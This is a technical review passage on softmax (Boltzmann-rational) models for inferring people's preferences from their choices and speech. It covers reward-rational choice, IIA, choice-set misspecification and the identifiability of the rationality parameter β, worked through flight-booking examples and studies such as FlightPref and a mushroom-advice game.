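A softmax over rewards doesn't apply directly to speech, because a sentence doesn't have a reward the way a flight does. Jeon and colleagues solve this with *reward-rational choice*, a framework that treats any kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A *grounding function* maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability that a person chooses an option is then given by a softmax over the options' average rewards.

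The set of options is sometimes explicit, as when a robot shows someone two paths and asks which is better, but often it is implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so her options are "off" and "do nothing". The grounding function maps "off" to the robot's path so far, followed by standing still, and "do nothing" to the path it would have taken. The robot can then treat being switched off as a comparison between two paths, and infer that she thought the rest of its plan was worse than stopping.

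When the speaker gives an instruction, the options are the sentences they could have used, and the grounding function maps each sentence to the flights it fits. Suppose the traveller can say "the JetBlue flight", "not JetBlue" or "any flight". "Not JetBlue" fits B and C, so its average reward is 0.375 under θ1 and 0.75 under θ2. At β = 1, a θ1 traveller says it with probability 0.24 and a θ2 traveller with probability 0.37, so hearing it raises the agent's credence in θ2 from 0.5 to 0.60.

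If the list also includes "the cheapest flight", "not JetBlue" raises the credence in θ2 only to 0.57, because someone who cared mainly about price might well have asked for the cheapest flight. In a similar example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot is told "Do not go into the water". The instruction is consistent with not moving at all, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would probably have told it to.

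They describe their treatment of language as equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, but the usual RSA speaker scores words by how well they convey a particular meaning, not by average reward.

The framework also makes it easy to combine evidence. If a traveller types a request and later clicks on a flight, the agent can multiply the two probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues add that when people can choose how to give feedback, that choice is also informative.

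### What the softmax takes for granted

A listener who uses the softmax assumes that only the difference between two options' rewards affects the odds of choosing one over the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, the standard two-option softmax for learning from pairwise comparisons, and warns that such assumptions often fail in practice.

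This assumption might fail for flights. If two flights are identical except that one costs 50 dollars more, hardly anyone who cares about price would ask for the more expensive one by mistake. If two flights differ in airline, departure time, stops and price, and the differences add up to the same small advantage for one of them, the comparison is much harder. I expect people to get it wrong more often, but the softmax gives both mistakes the same probability.

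The softmax also makes larger mistakes exponentially rarer. Suppose two flights differ only in price, and every extra 100 dollars lowers the traveller's utility by one point. At β = 2, she asks for the more expensive flight about 12 per cent of the time if it costs 100 dollars more, and about once in 22,000 times if it costs 500 dollars more. That makes sense if she is weighing up fares, but less sense if she taps the wrong row on her phone, since the price doesn't affect where her finger lands. An agent that assumes a softmax will treat the tap as strong evidence that she likes expensive flights.

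Kaufmann and colleagues describe a simple fix, taken from work on comparisons, that assumes people follow the softmax 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. The 500-dollar mistake then has a probability of about one in twenty, so the agent learns much less from it.

A softmax over a single reward function also rules out cycles, in which someone tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people have such preferences when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A traveller choosing among three flights might compare one pair on price, another on airline, and the third on departure time.

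Several people with different tastes cause a similar problem, such as a family sharing one booking account. Each member's choices might follow a softmax even though the family's combined choices do not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in such a group, and that the learner needs rankings of three or more options.

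### Two listings of the same flight

The most criticized assumption is independence from irrelevant alternatives. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a mathematical paper that uses Luce's model, acknowledges widespread dissatisfaction with it.

Suppose a booking site lists flight B twice, under two flight numbers. At β = 1, the extra listing lowers the chance that a θ1 traveller picks A from 0.48 to 0.37, and the chance that a θ2 traveller picks A from 0.27 to 0.19. The second drop is proportionally larger because B is the θ2 traveller's favourite. If the agent is certain that the traveller means A, its credence in θ1 is 0.66 instead of 0.64, even though the traveller has no new flight to choose from. With ten listings of B it would be 0.71, and it approaches 0.73 as the number of listings grows. If the site listed A twice instead, the credence would be 0.60.

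In the random-utility derivation, the extra evidence arises because each listing gets its own independent error, so a second listing gives B another chance to look better than it is. This is right for a traveller who sometimes taps a row at random, but not for one who is overrating cheap flights this morning, because she will overrate both listings equally. The problem arises only when some options have more copies than others. Copying every flight the same number of times would change nothing, as in Yellott's example of the drinks.

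Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with people choosing paths on a grid, not with speech. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The softmax predicts that only 23 per cent of them would go left, but 41 per cent did, so any effect of the extra paths was much smaller than predicted.

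Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options there are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s is the similarity between two options, which is highest when their features are identical and falls as their features become more different. If only exact copies count as similar, each listing of B gets half its usual weight, and the agent's credence in θ1 returns to 0.64. In the grid experiment, this model predicted that 47.5 per cent of people would go left, which did not differ significantly from the share who did.

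The remedy requires a designer to decide which features make options similar and how quickly similarity falls with distance. Bobu and colleagues call the second setting the bandwidth and fit it automatically. If the bandwidth is too narrow, two flights that leave ten minutes apart count as unrelated. A bandwidth that is too wide makes all flights equally similar, so the correction cancels out. At either extreme the model becomes an ordinary softmax, except that a very narrow bandwidth still treats exact copies as similar.

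The new model can also make inferences worse. When Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrators who followed the ordinary softmax, the new model assigned the true reward function a lower probability than the ordinary softmax did. They also asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, and checked how much the inferred preferences changed when the robot compared each demonstration with different samples of alternative paths. For single demonstrations, the new model's inferences were generally more consistent when the samples were small. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the ordinary softmax was more consistent, though it is unclear whether it was also more accurate.

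### Options the speaker never considered

The softmax also needs a list of what the speaker could have chosen, and the listener may get this list wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

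Freedman and colleagues studied such errors with simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds containing lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration among those she considered, and the robot interpreted it using a mistaken list of the demonstrations she had considered. They measured the robot's *regret*, which is how much true reward it lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. A negative number means the mistake helped. In the table, "the best option" is the best one on either list.

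| What the person considered, compared with the robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| More options, and both lists include the best option | 0.04 |
| Fewer options, and both lists include the best option | −0.04 |
| A partly different set, and both lists include the best option | −0.001 |
| Fewer options, and she missed the best option | 0.23 |
| A partly different set, and she missed the best option | 2.06 |

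The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. A few cases with very high regret, the worst almost 25, account for the high average in the last row.

The first two rows mirror each other because of a symmetry that Freedman and colleagues prove. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists. If mistaking the first list for the second makes the robot do worse by some amount, then mistaking the second for the first makes it do better by the same amount. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

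The robot learns the opposite of the truth when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. For example, she might choose the better of two terrible paths when the robot doesn't know about the worse one and assumes she turned down several good ones. This can happen only if the robot's list omits an option she considered or she considered only one option, because otherwise the list would include something worse than her choice.

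A traveller who overlooks a flight chooses from fewer options than the agent assumes, and how much this matters depends on which flight she missed. Suppose she clicks on A and the agent, assuming β = 5, raises its credence in θ1 to 0.93. If she overlooked the mid-priced flight C, an agent that knew this would have reached 0.92, so the mistake makes little difference. If she overlooked B, the right figure is 0.66, because a θ2 traveller who hasn't seen B is indifferent between A and C and picks A half the time, so the click is only weak evidence against θ2.

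If A was the only flight she noticed, her click is no evidence of her preferences, and the agent's credence should have stayed at 0.5. If she is a θ2 traveller, the agent becomes 93 per cent confident that she cares more about JetBlue than about cheapness, when the reverse is true. A higher β makes this worse, because the agent becomes more certain that she would have chosen B if she had wanted a cheap flight.

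Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a long list, since this makes the disastrous last row of the table less likely. But a long list does not help with a traveller who has overlooked her favourite flight. Their other suggestion, checking the list with the person, is more useful in that case. Before drawing any conclusions from a request for A, the agent could mention the cheaper flight, B. If she still wants A, the agent can reasonably count B among the options she turned down.

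## Can the rationality parameter be measured apart from the strength of the preferences?

So far the booking agent has known β and had to work out only the traveller's weights. A real agent starts out knowing neither, and her choices alone will never give it both. The softmax multiplies each reward by β, and the reward is itself a sum of the weights θ times the flight's features, φ(ξ):

β × r(ξ) = β × (θ · φ(ξ)) = (βθ) · φ(ξ)

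The chance that she refers to a flight therefore depends on β and θ only through their product.

The traveller with weights θ1 = (1, 0.5) and β = 5 refers to flight A with probability 0.90. Suppose a second traveller has weights five times as large, (5, 2.5), and a β one fifth as large, 1. She gets 5 points from A, 2.5 from B and 1.25 from C, so the exponentials are still 148.4, 12.2 and 3.5, and she also refers to A with probability 0.90. Her preferences are stronger than the first traveller's, but she follows them less carefully. Their choice probabilities match on every possible set of flights, so collecting more requests can't distinguish them. If the agent initially treats the first traveller as three times as likely as the second, that ratio will be the same after a thousand requests.

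The same problem arises in the study of competitive games. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes it as confusing a highly rational player in a low-stakes game with an irrational player in a high-stakes one.

The confusion is harmless when the agent only has to book the best flight for one person, because both travellers rank every set of flights in the same order. It matters when the agent compares one traveller's preferences with something else. Suppose the careful traveller, who prefers A to B by half a point, has to take the same flight as a colleague who has β = 1 and prefers B to A by one point. If the agent assumes β = 1 for both, it infers that the careful traveller prefers A by 2.5 points. It then books A, although B would give the pair a higher total reward.

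### Fixing the scale of the weights

One way to break the tie is to decide in advance how large the weights are. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do this in a system that personalises a text generator from a user's choices between pairs of outputs. They require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, a constraint that mathematicians call the *simplex*. Once the system has estimated the product βθ, the sum of its components is β, and dividing the product by that sum gives the weights. (Shen and colleagues use the temperature τ, which is 1/β.)

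For both travellers above, the product of β and the weights is (5, 2.5). The simplex constraint therefore gives β = 7.5 and weights of about (0.67, 0.33), though other conventions give different values.

| What the analyst fixes | Resulting weights or rewards | β |
|---|---|---|
| The weights add up to 1 | Weights (0.67, 0.33) | 7.5 |
| The squared weights add up to 1 | Weights (0.89, 0.45) | 5.6 |
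| The larger weight is 1 | Weights (1, 0.5) | 5 |
| The best flight scores 1 and the worst scores 0 | Rewards 1, 0.33 and 0 | 3.75 |

All four rows predict the same choices. A value of β therefore means little unless it comes with the scale of the rewards.

Virk and colleagues use the second convention. If the analyst assumes the wrong size for the weights, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the ratios between the weights are unaffected. In their simulations, the error in those ratios stayed low even when the assumed size was a tenth of the true size or ten times as large.

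The last convention comes from Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which measures how closely an agent's choices track expected utility. Helzner sets the utility of the best consequence to 1 and the worst to 0, and compares fitted values only between agents who face the same set of consequences. The flight example shows why this restriction is needed. If the site adds flight D, which is neither JetBlue nor cheap (0, 0), the range of rewards widens and the traveller's β rises from 3.75 to 5, although nothing about her has changed.

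Restricting the weights to the simplex also rules out some travellers. Weights can't be negative, so the designer has to know beforehand whether each feature counts for or against an option. For someone who doesn't care about any of the features, the product of β and the weights is zero, which is impossible if β is positive and the weights add up to one. The model can only approximate her as a person who cares as much as everyone else but chooses almost at random, which is a serious mistake if an agent is choosing whose wishes to satisfy.

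Fixing the scale does not help when the options vary too little. If the JetBlue flight on every screen costs exactly 50 dollars more than its rival, and they are otherwise identical, the agent learns only whether she will pay an extra 50 dollars to fly JetBlue. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons, however many there are, give no direct information about any direction in the space of weights along which the options never differ.

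### Why a perfect chooser hides the scale

If the agent knew β and it was finite, it could measure the strength of a traveller's preferences by counting her mistakes. At β = 1, if she asks for A about 12 times as often as B, she must value A about 2.5 points more than B, because the natural logarithm of 12 is about 2.5.

At infinite β she makes no mistakes, so her requests are the same whether her favourite flight beats the next one by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. Multiplying all her weights by the same positive number never changes which flight is best. Each choice only constrains the weights. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that a choice doesn't change the relative credences of the reward functions that make the chosen option the unique best one. Choices from many different screens can still narrow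 down the ratios between the weights, but not their overall size.

This applies to the flight task, where Lin and colleagues set β to infinity. If two people have positive weights on JetBlue and 0 on everything else, they ask for the same flights even if one weight is 1 and the other is smaller, so the model cannot distinguish them by their references to flights. It can distinguish them by how they describe their preferences, because the network that scores those descriptions takes the weights themselves as input. If people who care more about JetBlue use stronger words, then "I love JetBlue" is evidence for the larger weight.

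### Estimating β from choices

The simplest approach is to assume that β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often did this implicitly, by leaving β out of the formula, or else used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. The assumption does not harm predictions if the weights can take any size, because the fitted weights absorb β. But if the weights have a fixed scale, it is a strong claim about people. For example, Shen and colleagues scale their comparisons so that no output can beat another by more than one point. Setting β = 1 would then mean that people never choose the better output more than 73 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice.

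Ghosal and colleagues instead estimate β in a *calibration* phase. They give a person a reward function r′ to pursue, observe what she chooses, and find the β that makes those choices most probable. For a traveller choosing flights, the formula is

β̂ = argmax over β of Σ [β r′(ξ) − log Σ exp(β r′(ξ′))]

The outer sum runs over the choices she made, and the inner sum over the flights she could have chosen each time. The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the softmax probability. Since r′ is known, β is the only unknown, and the scale ambiguity disappears. Setting the derivative to zero shows that β̂ is the value at which the average reward the softmax predicts equals the average reward of the flights she chose.

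Suppose the agent asks the traveller to book for a customer with weights (1, 0.5), and she chooses among A, B and C twenty times. She picks A thirteen times, B four times and C three times, for an average reward of 0.79. The softmax predicts that average at β = 2.1, so the estimate is 2.1, with a standard error of about 0.8. Any value between about 0.6 and 3.6 is reasonably compatible with her choices.

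The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues use the same amount of data, five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards. They also ran a study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a grid navigation task. To test the method on one reward function, they fitted β to each person's feedback on the other four. The participants gave no instructions in words.

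Speech would add a problem, because the agent doesn't observe which flight the traveller chose. It would have to sum over the flights she might have meant, and any error in its model of her wording would distort β̂. It could ask her to click on flights during calibration, but it would then have to assume that she is as careful when she speaks as when she clicks.

Calibration also requires the person to pursue someone else's preferences as if they were her own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult, although they cite work in a driving simulator where calibration succeeded. A traveller who has to keep checking a list of points may make more mistakes than she would with her own money, or she may make fewer because the list spells out trade-offs that she would otherwise have to judge by feel.

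Even a good estimate of β for one reward function may be wrong for another. In the simulations, β̂ was nearly constant across reward functions for people who neglected the future, but varied more for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic.

Estimating β is also difficult when a traveller picks the best flight every time, because the likelihood keeps rising with β and no finite value maximises it. If she makes ten choices between two flights that differ by one point, the probability that she gets them all right is 0.94 at β = 5 and over 0.999 at β = 10, so the data barely distinguish the two values. Helzner points out that a prior over β restores a sensible estimate. But that estimate depends heavily on the prior, so it would be better to give her some harder choices.

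### Inferring β and the weights together

An agent that cannot calibrate can infer β from the same choices it uses to infer the weights. It puts a prior on both and updates them according to how consistently the traveller chooses. Suppose it considers θ1 and θ2, each with β = 1 or β = 5, and treats the four combinations as equally likely. If she clicks on A four times in a row, the probability it gives to β = 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.92. If she clicks on A twice and B twice, that probability falls to 0.19, because a careful traveller with either set of weights would have stuck to one flight.

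The inference works only because θ1 and θ2 are on the same scale. If we add a fifth hypothesis, equally likely at the start, with weights (5, 2.5) and β = 1, it predicts the same choices as θ1 with β = 5. After four clicks on A, these two hypotheses are still equally likely, and the agent's credence in β = 5 is only 0.48. The agent can tell that the traveller chooses consistently, but not whether this is due to a high β or strong preferences.

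Shen and colleagues carry out this kind of joint inference with a simplex constraint and a broad prior on the temperature. They sample from the joint posterior and average over the temperature to get the weights. They tested the method on simulated users who followed their model and prior exactly. The 90 per cent intervals for βθ, the weights divided by the temperature, contained the true value 88.9 per cent of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25. Choices determine this product directly, and the result doesn't show how well the method would separate the weights from the temperature for people who depart from the model.

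Virk and colleagues use a more direct method. They estimate the ratio of weights to temperature by least squares, then rescale it to the size assumed for the weights. They prove that the errors in both the weights and the temperature shrink with the square root of the number of observations, as long as the players don't choose uniformly at random and the features vary enough to identify the weights.

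Such guarantees are not very informative about small samples. Helzner's simulated agents choose between uncertain prospects, so he has to infer their beliefs and utilities as well as their sensitivity. His model recovered the sensitivity well but could barely separate beliefs from utilities, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. In theory, including choices with known probabilities should separate them, but with the total number of choices held constant, it narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1 per cent. A booking agent would face the same problem with a traveller who avoids an airline, since she might dislike it or expect it to be late.

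### A separate value for each speaker or kind of feedback

People differ in how careful they are, so an agent that serves many people may need a separate β for each person. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study a planner that allocates a resource, such as electricity, among people with private costs. The planner adds up everyone's costs, so it needs them on a common scale. Money provides that scale, and the system's payments are known.

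The procedure first estimates each person's product βθ from ordinary choices. It then asks her to choose between two options with the same allocation but different payments. The allocations cancel out, so the log-odds that she takes the larger payment equal β times the difference in payment. Dividing βθ by β gives her preference weights θ in units of money.

A booking agent could do the same by offering two identical seats, one of which comes with a 20-dollar refund. If a traveller takes the refund 88 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 2, so her β is 2 / 20 = 0.1 per dollar. If her other choices show that β times the value she places on JetBlue is 5, then JetBlue is worth 5 / 0.1 = 50 dollars to her. Landolt and colleagues prove that the possible error grows in proportion to 1/β, so the method needs more data from people who choose more randomly.

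This mathematical result assumes that she is as careful about the refund as about everything else. But a refund on an otherwise identical seat is very easy to spot. If she takes it 99.9 per cent of the time, the agent will estimate a β of 0.35 per dollar and conclude that JetBlue is worth only about 14 dollars to her, even if her β for harder choices is 0.1. Landolt and colleagues say that any pair of allocations would work in principle, and that they chose identical ones to simplify the analysis. Attaching refunds to different flights would be a more realistic test.

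The same person may also give one kind of feedback more reliably than another. Ghosal and colleagues argue that comparing two options is often easier than demonstrating what one wants, and they fit a separate β to each kind of feedback. In their study, slippery controls made demonstrations hard to perform, but people answered comparisons almost perfectly.

An agent can learn the ratio of two β values without knowing the scale of the weights. If the product of β and the weights is (5, 2.5) for a traveller's clicks and (2, 1) for her spoken requests, then β is 2.5 times as high for her clicks, as long as her preferences are the same in both. The ratio is enough for many purposes, because the agent can use it to decide how much to trust each kind of feedback when they conflict. But the agent has to estimate each additional β from a smaller share of the data.

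### The speaker's words and the listener's own noise

In the standard Rational Speech Acts model, utterance rationality, β_S, does not have the same scale ambiguity, because usefulness is a log probability, whose scale is fixed. However, changing other parts of the model can have similar effects to changing β_S.

In the earlier display of a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 at β_S = 1 and 0.71 at β_S = 2. If people in an experiment choose the blue square 71 per cent of the time, they may be assuming β_S = 2 and choosing objects in proportion to their beliefs. Or they may be assuming β_S = 1, giving the blue square a probability of 0.6, and choosing it more often than that. In the second case, a softmax with its own inverse temperature of about 2.3 would turn their beliefs into the same 71 per cent.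 Listeners' choices on this display cannot separate the two explanations, however many are collected. Data from speakers could, because a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" 67 per cent of the time at β_S = 1 and 80 per cent at β_S = 2.

The depth of reasoning can also be confused with the rationality parameter. A listener can reason about a speaker who anticipates a pragmatic listener rather than a literal one. With this extra layer, β_S = 1 gives the blue square a probability of 0.636. A listener without the extra layer gives the same probability at β_S = 1.32, and the two listeners agree about every other word too. Scontras and colleagues report that researchers have found this trade-off in practice, so they cannot identify both parameters.

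Scontras and colleagues conclude that fitted values of β_S generally have no direct theoretical interpretation. Word length or frequency can suggest how much effort an utterance takes, but nothing comparable suggests a value for β_S. Experimenters can't easily manipulate it either, because telling participants that a speaker is more or less rational may lead them to draw unintended inferences. Scontras and colleagues recommend putting a prior on β_S and fitting it to the data. Most models in this tradition use values between 0 and 20. If a model fits the data only with a negative value, they take that as a sign that something else in the model is wrong, such as the list of utterances.

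### What more reasoning can and cannot replace

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, dispute the idea that β_S and depth are two versions of the same thing. They show that each step of the reasoning increases, or at least never decreases, the quantity

G = H(U | M) + β_S × E[V]

Here E[V] is the average usefulness of the speaker's words, and H(U | M) is the entropy of her words given what she means, which is highest when she picks words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret departing from random speech as effort, so β_S sets how much effort the speaker will make for a given gain in usefulness. The softmax speaker maximises G for a fixed listener, and the listener who applies Bayes' rule maximises it for a fixed speaker. Alternating between these two steps moves the speaker and listener towards a stable pair of strategies, and the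 depth is the number of steps they take.

On the display with the blue square, further layers of reasoning at β_S = 1 raise the listener's probability for the blue square from 0.636 to 0.652 and then 0.660, but never above two thirds. If a listener chooses in proportion to her beliefs and picks the blue square 80 per cent of the time, she must therefore be assuming a higher β_S, however many layers she uses.

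Below a critical value of β_S, extra layers can make communication worse. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that this value is 1 in a simple case with equally likely meanings, as many words as meanings, no costs, and words that all apply at least slightly to every meaning. The best solution gives each meaning its own word when β_S is above 1, but is to speak at random when β_S is below 1, because being understood isn't worth the effort. In their simulation of such a case, adding layers made the speaker's words more useful at β_S = 1.2 and less useful at 0.9. Raising β_S and adding layers therefore have opposite effects at 0.9, although they look alike at 1.2.

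Zaslavsky and colleagues also propose a modified model based on *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory about compressing messages when some error is tolerable. It measures effort by how much information the words carry about the meaning, instead of by how far the choice of words departs from randomness. Suppose the speaker can also say "friend", which fits every person she might mean. At β_S = 0.5, the standard speaker uses all the available words almost equally often, while the modified one always says "friend". Both are uninformative, so a low β_S can describe a speaker who chooses words erratically or one who is consistently vague, depending on the model.

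They fitted both models to data from an earlier experiment by Vogel and colleagues, in which people heard a word such as "glasses" and picked one of several figures. The standard model fitted best at β_S = 0.9 with one layer of reasoning, and its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.98. The modified model fitted best at β_S = 1.2 with five layers, with a correlation of 0.97. The fits are almost equally good, but the two estimates for the same listeners fall on opposite sides of the critical value.

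## Which values have been used with human speakers, and how well did they work?

In 2022, two teams tested listeners of this kind on things people had said. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity for people typing requests to a booking assistant, and they report no other value. Sumers and colleagues tried ten values of β_S for people advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick, and chose 3 because it gave their listeners the best results. Neither value is therefore a measurement of how careful people are. The two values also don't conflict, because β describes how people choose flights and β_S describes how they choose words.

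### Booking flights for a stranger

Lin and colleagues built a game called FlightPref and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play it in pairs. One player acted as a customer and the other as her new personal assistant. The customer received eight randomly drawn weights, which the assistant could not see, and had to pretend to like or dislike flights according to them.

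In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer typed a description of the one she wanted, the best one under her weights. In each of the next five rounds they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess which one she wanted or ask her for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for help lost 20. A guess therefore gained points on average only if the assistant was more than 80 per cent sure. Players earned a 20-cent bonus for every 25 points, so the customer had a reason to give descriptions that would still be useful in later rounds.

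The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games, or about three a game. Some customers described only the flight in front of them ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others tried to list everything they liked and disliked, but still left unclear how they would trade one feature against another.

Lin and colleagues kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing and used the others to develop their networks, which used BERT, an early language model from Google, to process the utterances. In the test games, the model played the assistant. After each utterance, it updated the probability of every set of weights and used the average weights as its best guess. To score the guess, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and measured how often the guessed and true weights favoured the same flight, which they call *held-out accuracy*. Random choice would score 33 per cent.

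### What each kind of evidence added

The main comparison varied the nearsightedness weight α, which sets how much the listener treats an utterance as a request for one of the available flights rather than as a description of the customer's tastes.

| Listener | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uses only the flight she seems to want (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Uses only her words as a description (α = 0) | 57.8% |
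| Uses both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Uses whichever of the first two does better in each round | 62.9% |

The listener that used both did significantly better than either of the first two, but it beat the description-only listener by only 1.3 points. A listener given the exact values of two of the customer's eight weights, chosen at random, and nothing about the other six would score 51.5 per cent, and one given three would score 60.2. The best realistic listener therefore did roughly as well as one given three weights. There is no comparable human score, because the human assistants only chose from the next set of flights.

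Descriptions helped most in the early rounds. Customers tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about, so one sentence could reveal the most important weights. Knowing only which flight a customer wanted was weaker evidence, because many different sets of weights would have made that flight the best of the three.

As the game went on, the flights became more informative. Customers kept mentioning the same few features, but each new set of flights tested a different trade-off, and the best flight depended on all eight weights. In one round, the customer's words were informative about price and stops but did not mention arrival time. The flight she wanted was best if she liked arriving late, a preference that the listener using only flights inferred but the listener using only descriptions missed.

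The combined listener's lead over the flight-only listener therefore tended to shrink with more utterances, while its lead over the description-only listener tended to grow. The lead over the description-only listener became statistically significant only after five or more utterances. That result rests on few test cases, since fewer than 25 had five utterances and fewer than 25 had six, so Lin and colleagues pooled the two groups.

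The two kinds of evidence also suited different messages. After "the cheaper the better", the flight-only listener was 37 percentage points more accurate than the description-only one. After a long message that ruled out Delta and American and praised long stopovers, it was 52 points less accurate. The last row of the table shows what a listener could gain by telling such messages apart. It is an *oracle*, meaning that it uses the customer's true weights, which no real listener has. A real listener would have to tell the messages apart using their content or other information about the customer. A listener with α fixed at 0.5 does not try to tell them apart in advance.

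Lin and colleagues also tested two listeners that inferred the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely a customer with given weights was to use those words. They scored 53.6 and 52.7 per cent. Modelling the speaker therefore raised the score by about six points, several times the gain from adding the evidence from flights to the evidence from descriptions.

### Was infinity the right value?

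Lin and colleagues justify their choice of β in one sentence, saying that speakers in their task tended to refer mainly to the best option. They don't report how often customers described a different flight, or how the listener would have done with a finite β.

The assumption is plausible for this game. The customer's task was to describe the best flight, and she had her exact weights in front of her. If she described the wrong flight and the assistant booked it, both players lost 100 points. A real traveller has to decide whether she would rather save 40 dollars or avoid a stopover, and she may not have decided before she speaks.

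The choice of test games also favours an infinite β. A slip by the customer lowered the score so much that games containing one were less likely to be among the 91 with the highest scores. To score highly, an assistant also had to guess correctly without asking for help, which is much easier when the customer has described her general tastes. Part of the description-only listener's advantage may therefore come from testing it on customers who were good at describing their tastes.

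The customer's slips can't simply be counted, because the data record her words, the flights and her weights, but not which flight she had in mind. When Lin and colleagues trained the base listener, they labelled each utterance with the best flight. If a customer described the second-best flight by mistake, the network learned from her words as if they were an unusual way of asking for the best one. The base listener later failed to pick the best flight 26 per cent of the time, and some of those failures may have been the customer's mistakes rather than the network's. Setting β to infinity therefore moved the noise in her choice of flight into the reference model.

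In one test, Lin and colleagues skipped the update in every round where the base listener had picked the wrong flight. After six utterances, this widened the combined listener's lead over the description-only listener by 4 points, to 6, so misunderstandings of all kinds had together reduced its lead by roughly 4 points. A finite β might recover some of those points, but not when the customer had described the right flight and the network had misinterpreted her description.

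Even if customers nearly always described the best flight, β could still be finite. At β = 10, a customer choosing between two flights would describe the worse one about once in 22,000 times if it was a full point worse, but 27 per cent of the time if it was only 0.1 points worse. If most sets of flights had a clear winner, she would almost always describe the best one.

However, she would make most of her mistakes when choosing between options she values almost equally, and a listener that assumes infinite β relies heavily on those choices. If she asks for a JetBlue flight over a very similar flight on another airline that is 90 dollars cheaper, and elsewhere turns down JetBlue when it costs 100 dollars more, the listener concludes that JetBlue is worth an extra 90 to 100 dollars to her. If the first request was a mistake, the true value may be 80 dollars.

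The same model has a second noise setting, which Lin and colleagues did not set to an extreme. The network that predicts descriptions divides its scores by a temperature of 3 before turning them into probabilities, which makes its predictions less confident. As with β and the weights, this number means little on its own, because the scale of the scores depends on the network.

An infinite β also implies that the speaker aims to get the listener to choose the single best option. She might instead care about how good the listener's choice is, whichever option it is. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated both kinds of speaker and noted that a single formula covers them, with a β of infinity for the first and 1 for the second. Their speakers could state the value of one colour or shape to help a listener choose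 among three coloured shapes. The first kind got the listener to choose the best shape slightly more often (77 per cent of the time against 74), but the second earned more reward on average (1.28 points against 1.18) because it also steered the listener away from bad shapes.

### Advising tourists about mushrooms

The following year, Sumers and colleagues tested the second kind of speaker against human behaviour. They recruited 119 people on the research platform Prolific to play a guide for mushroom-picking tourists, and excluded those who failed comprehension or attention checks. The remaining 99 guides each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 pieces of advice.

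Each mushroom's value was the sum of the points for its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its marking (spots 1, solid 0, stripes −1), so a spotted green mushroom was worth 3 points and a striped blue one −3. The researchers shuffled the values between participants, so that green was not always the valuable colour, and converted the answers back afterwards. The guides could look up all the values at any time.

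Each tourist visited a patch of three mushrooms, which the guide could see, and then zero, one or three more patches, which she couldn't. The tourist picked one mushroom from each patch, so the horizon H, the total number of picks, was 1, 2 or 4. Unlike the customers in the flight game, the guide could not word her advice freely. She chose one piece of advice from drop-down menus, either an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a *description*, such as "spotted is +1". There were nine instructions, one for each kind of mushroom, and 16 descriptions, each of which assigned a value of −2, −1, 1 or 2 to one feature (green, blue, spotted or striped).

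The model assumes that the guide thinks about what a literal listener would do with her advice. After an instruction, he takes that mushroom if he finds it and otherwise picks at random. After a description, he believes the stated value, expects every other feature to be worth zero on average, and chooses by a softmax with an inverse temperature of 3. The usefulness of an utterance is the reward he can then expect:

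U(u | θ, M, H) = (1/H) × U_present(u | θ, M) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u | θ)

U_present is his average reward in the patch the guide can see, and U_future is his average reward across all 84 possible patches. The guide chooses advice with probability proportional to exp(β_S × U). The model has no separate step in which she picks a mushroom to refer to, so it has no counterpart to the β that Lin and colleagues set to infinity.

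Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). Applying the rules above gives these scores for five of the things she could say:

| Advice | This patch (score at H = 1) | Average future patch | Score at H = 2 | Score at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
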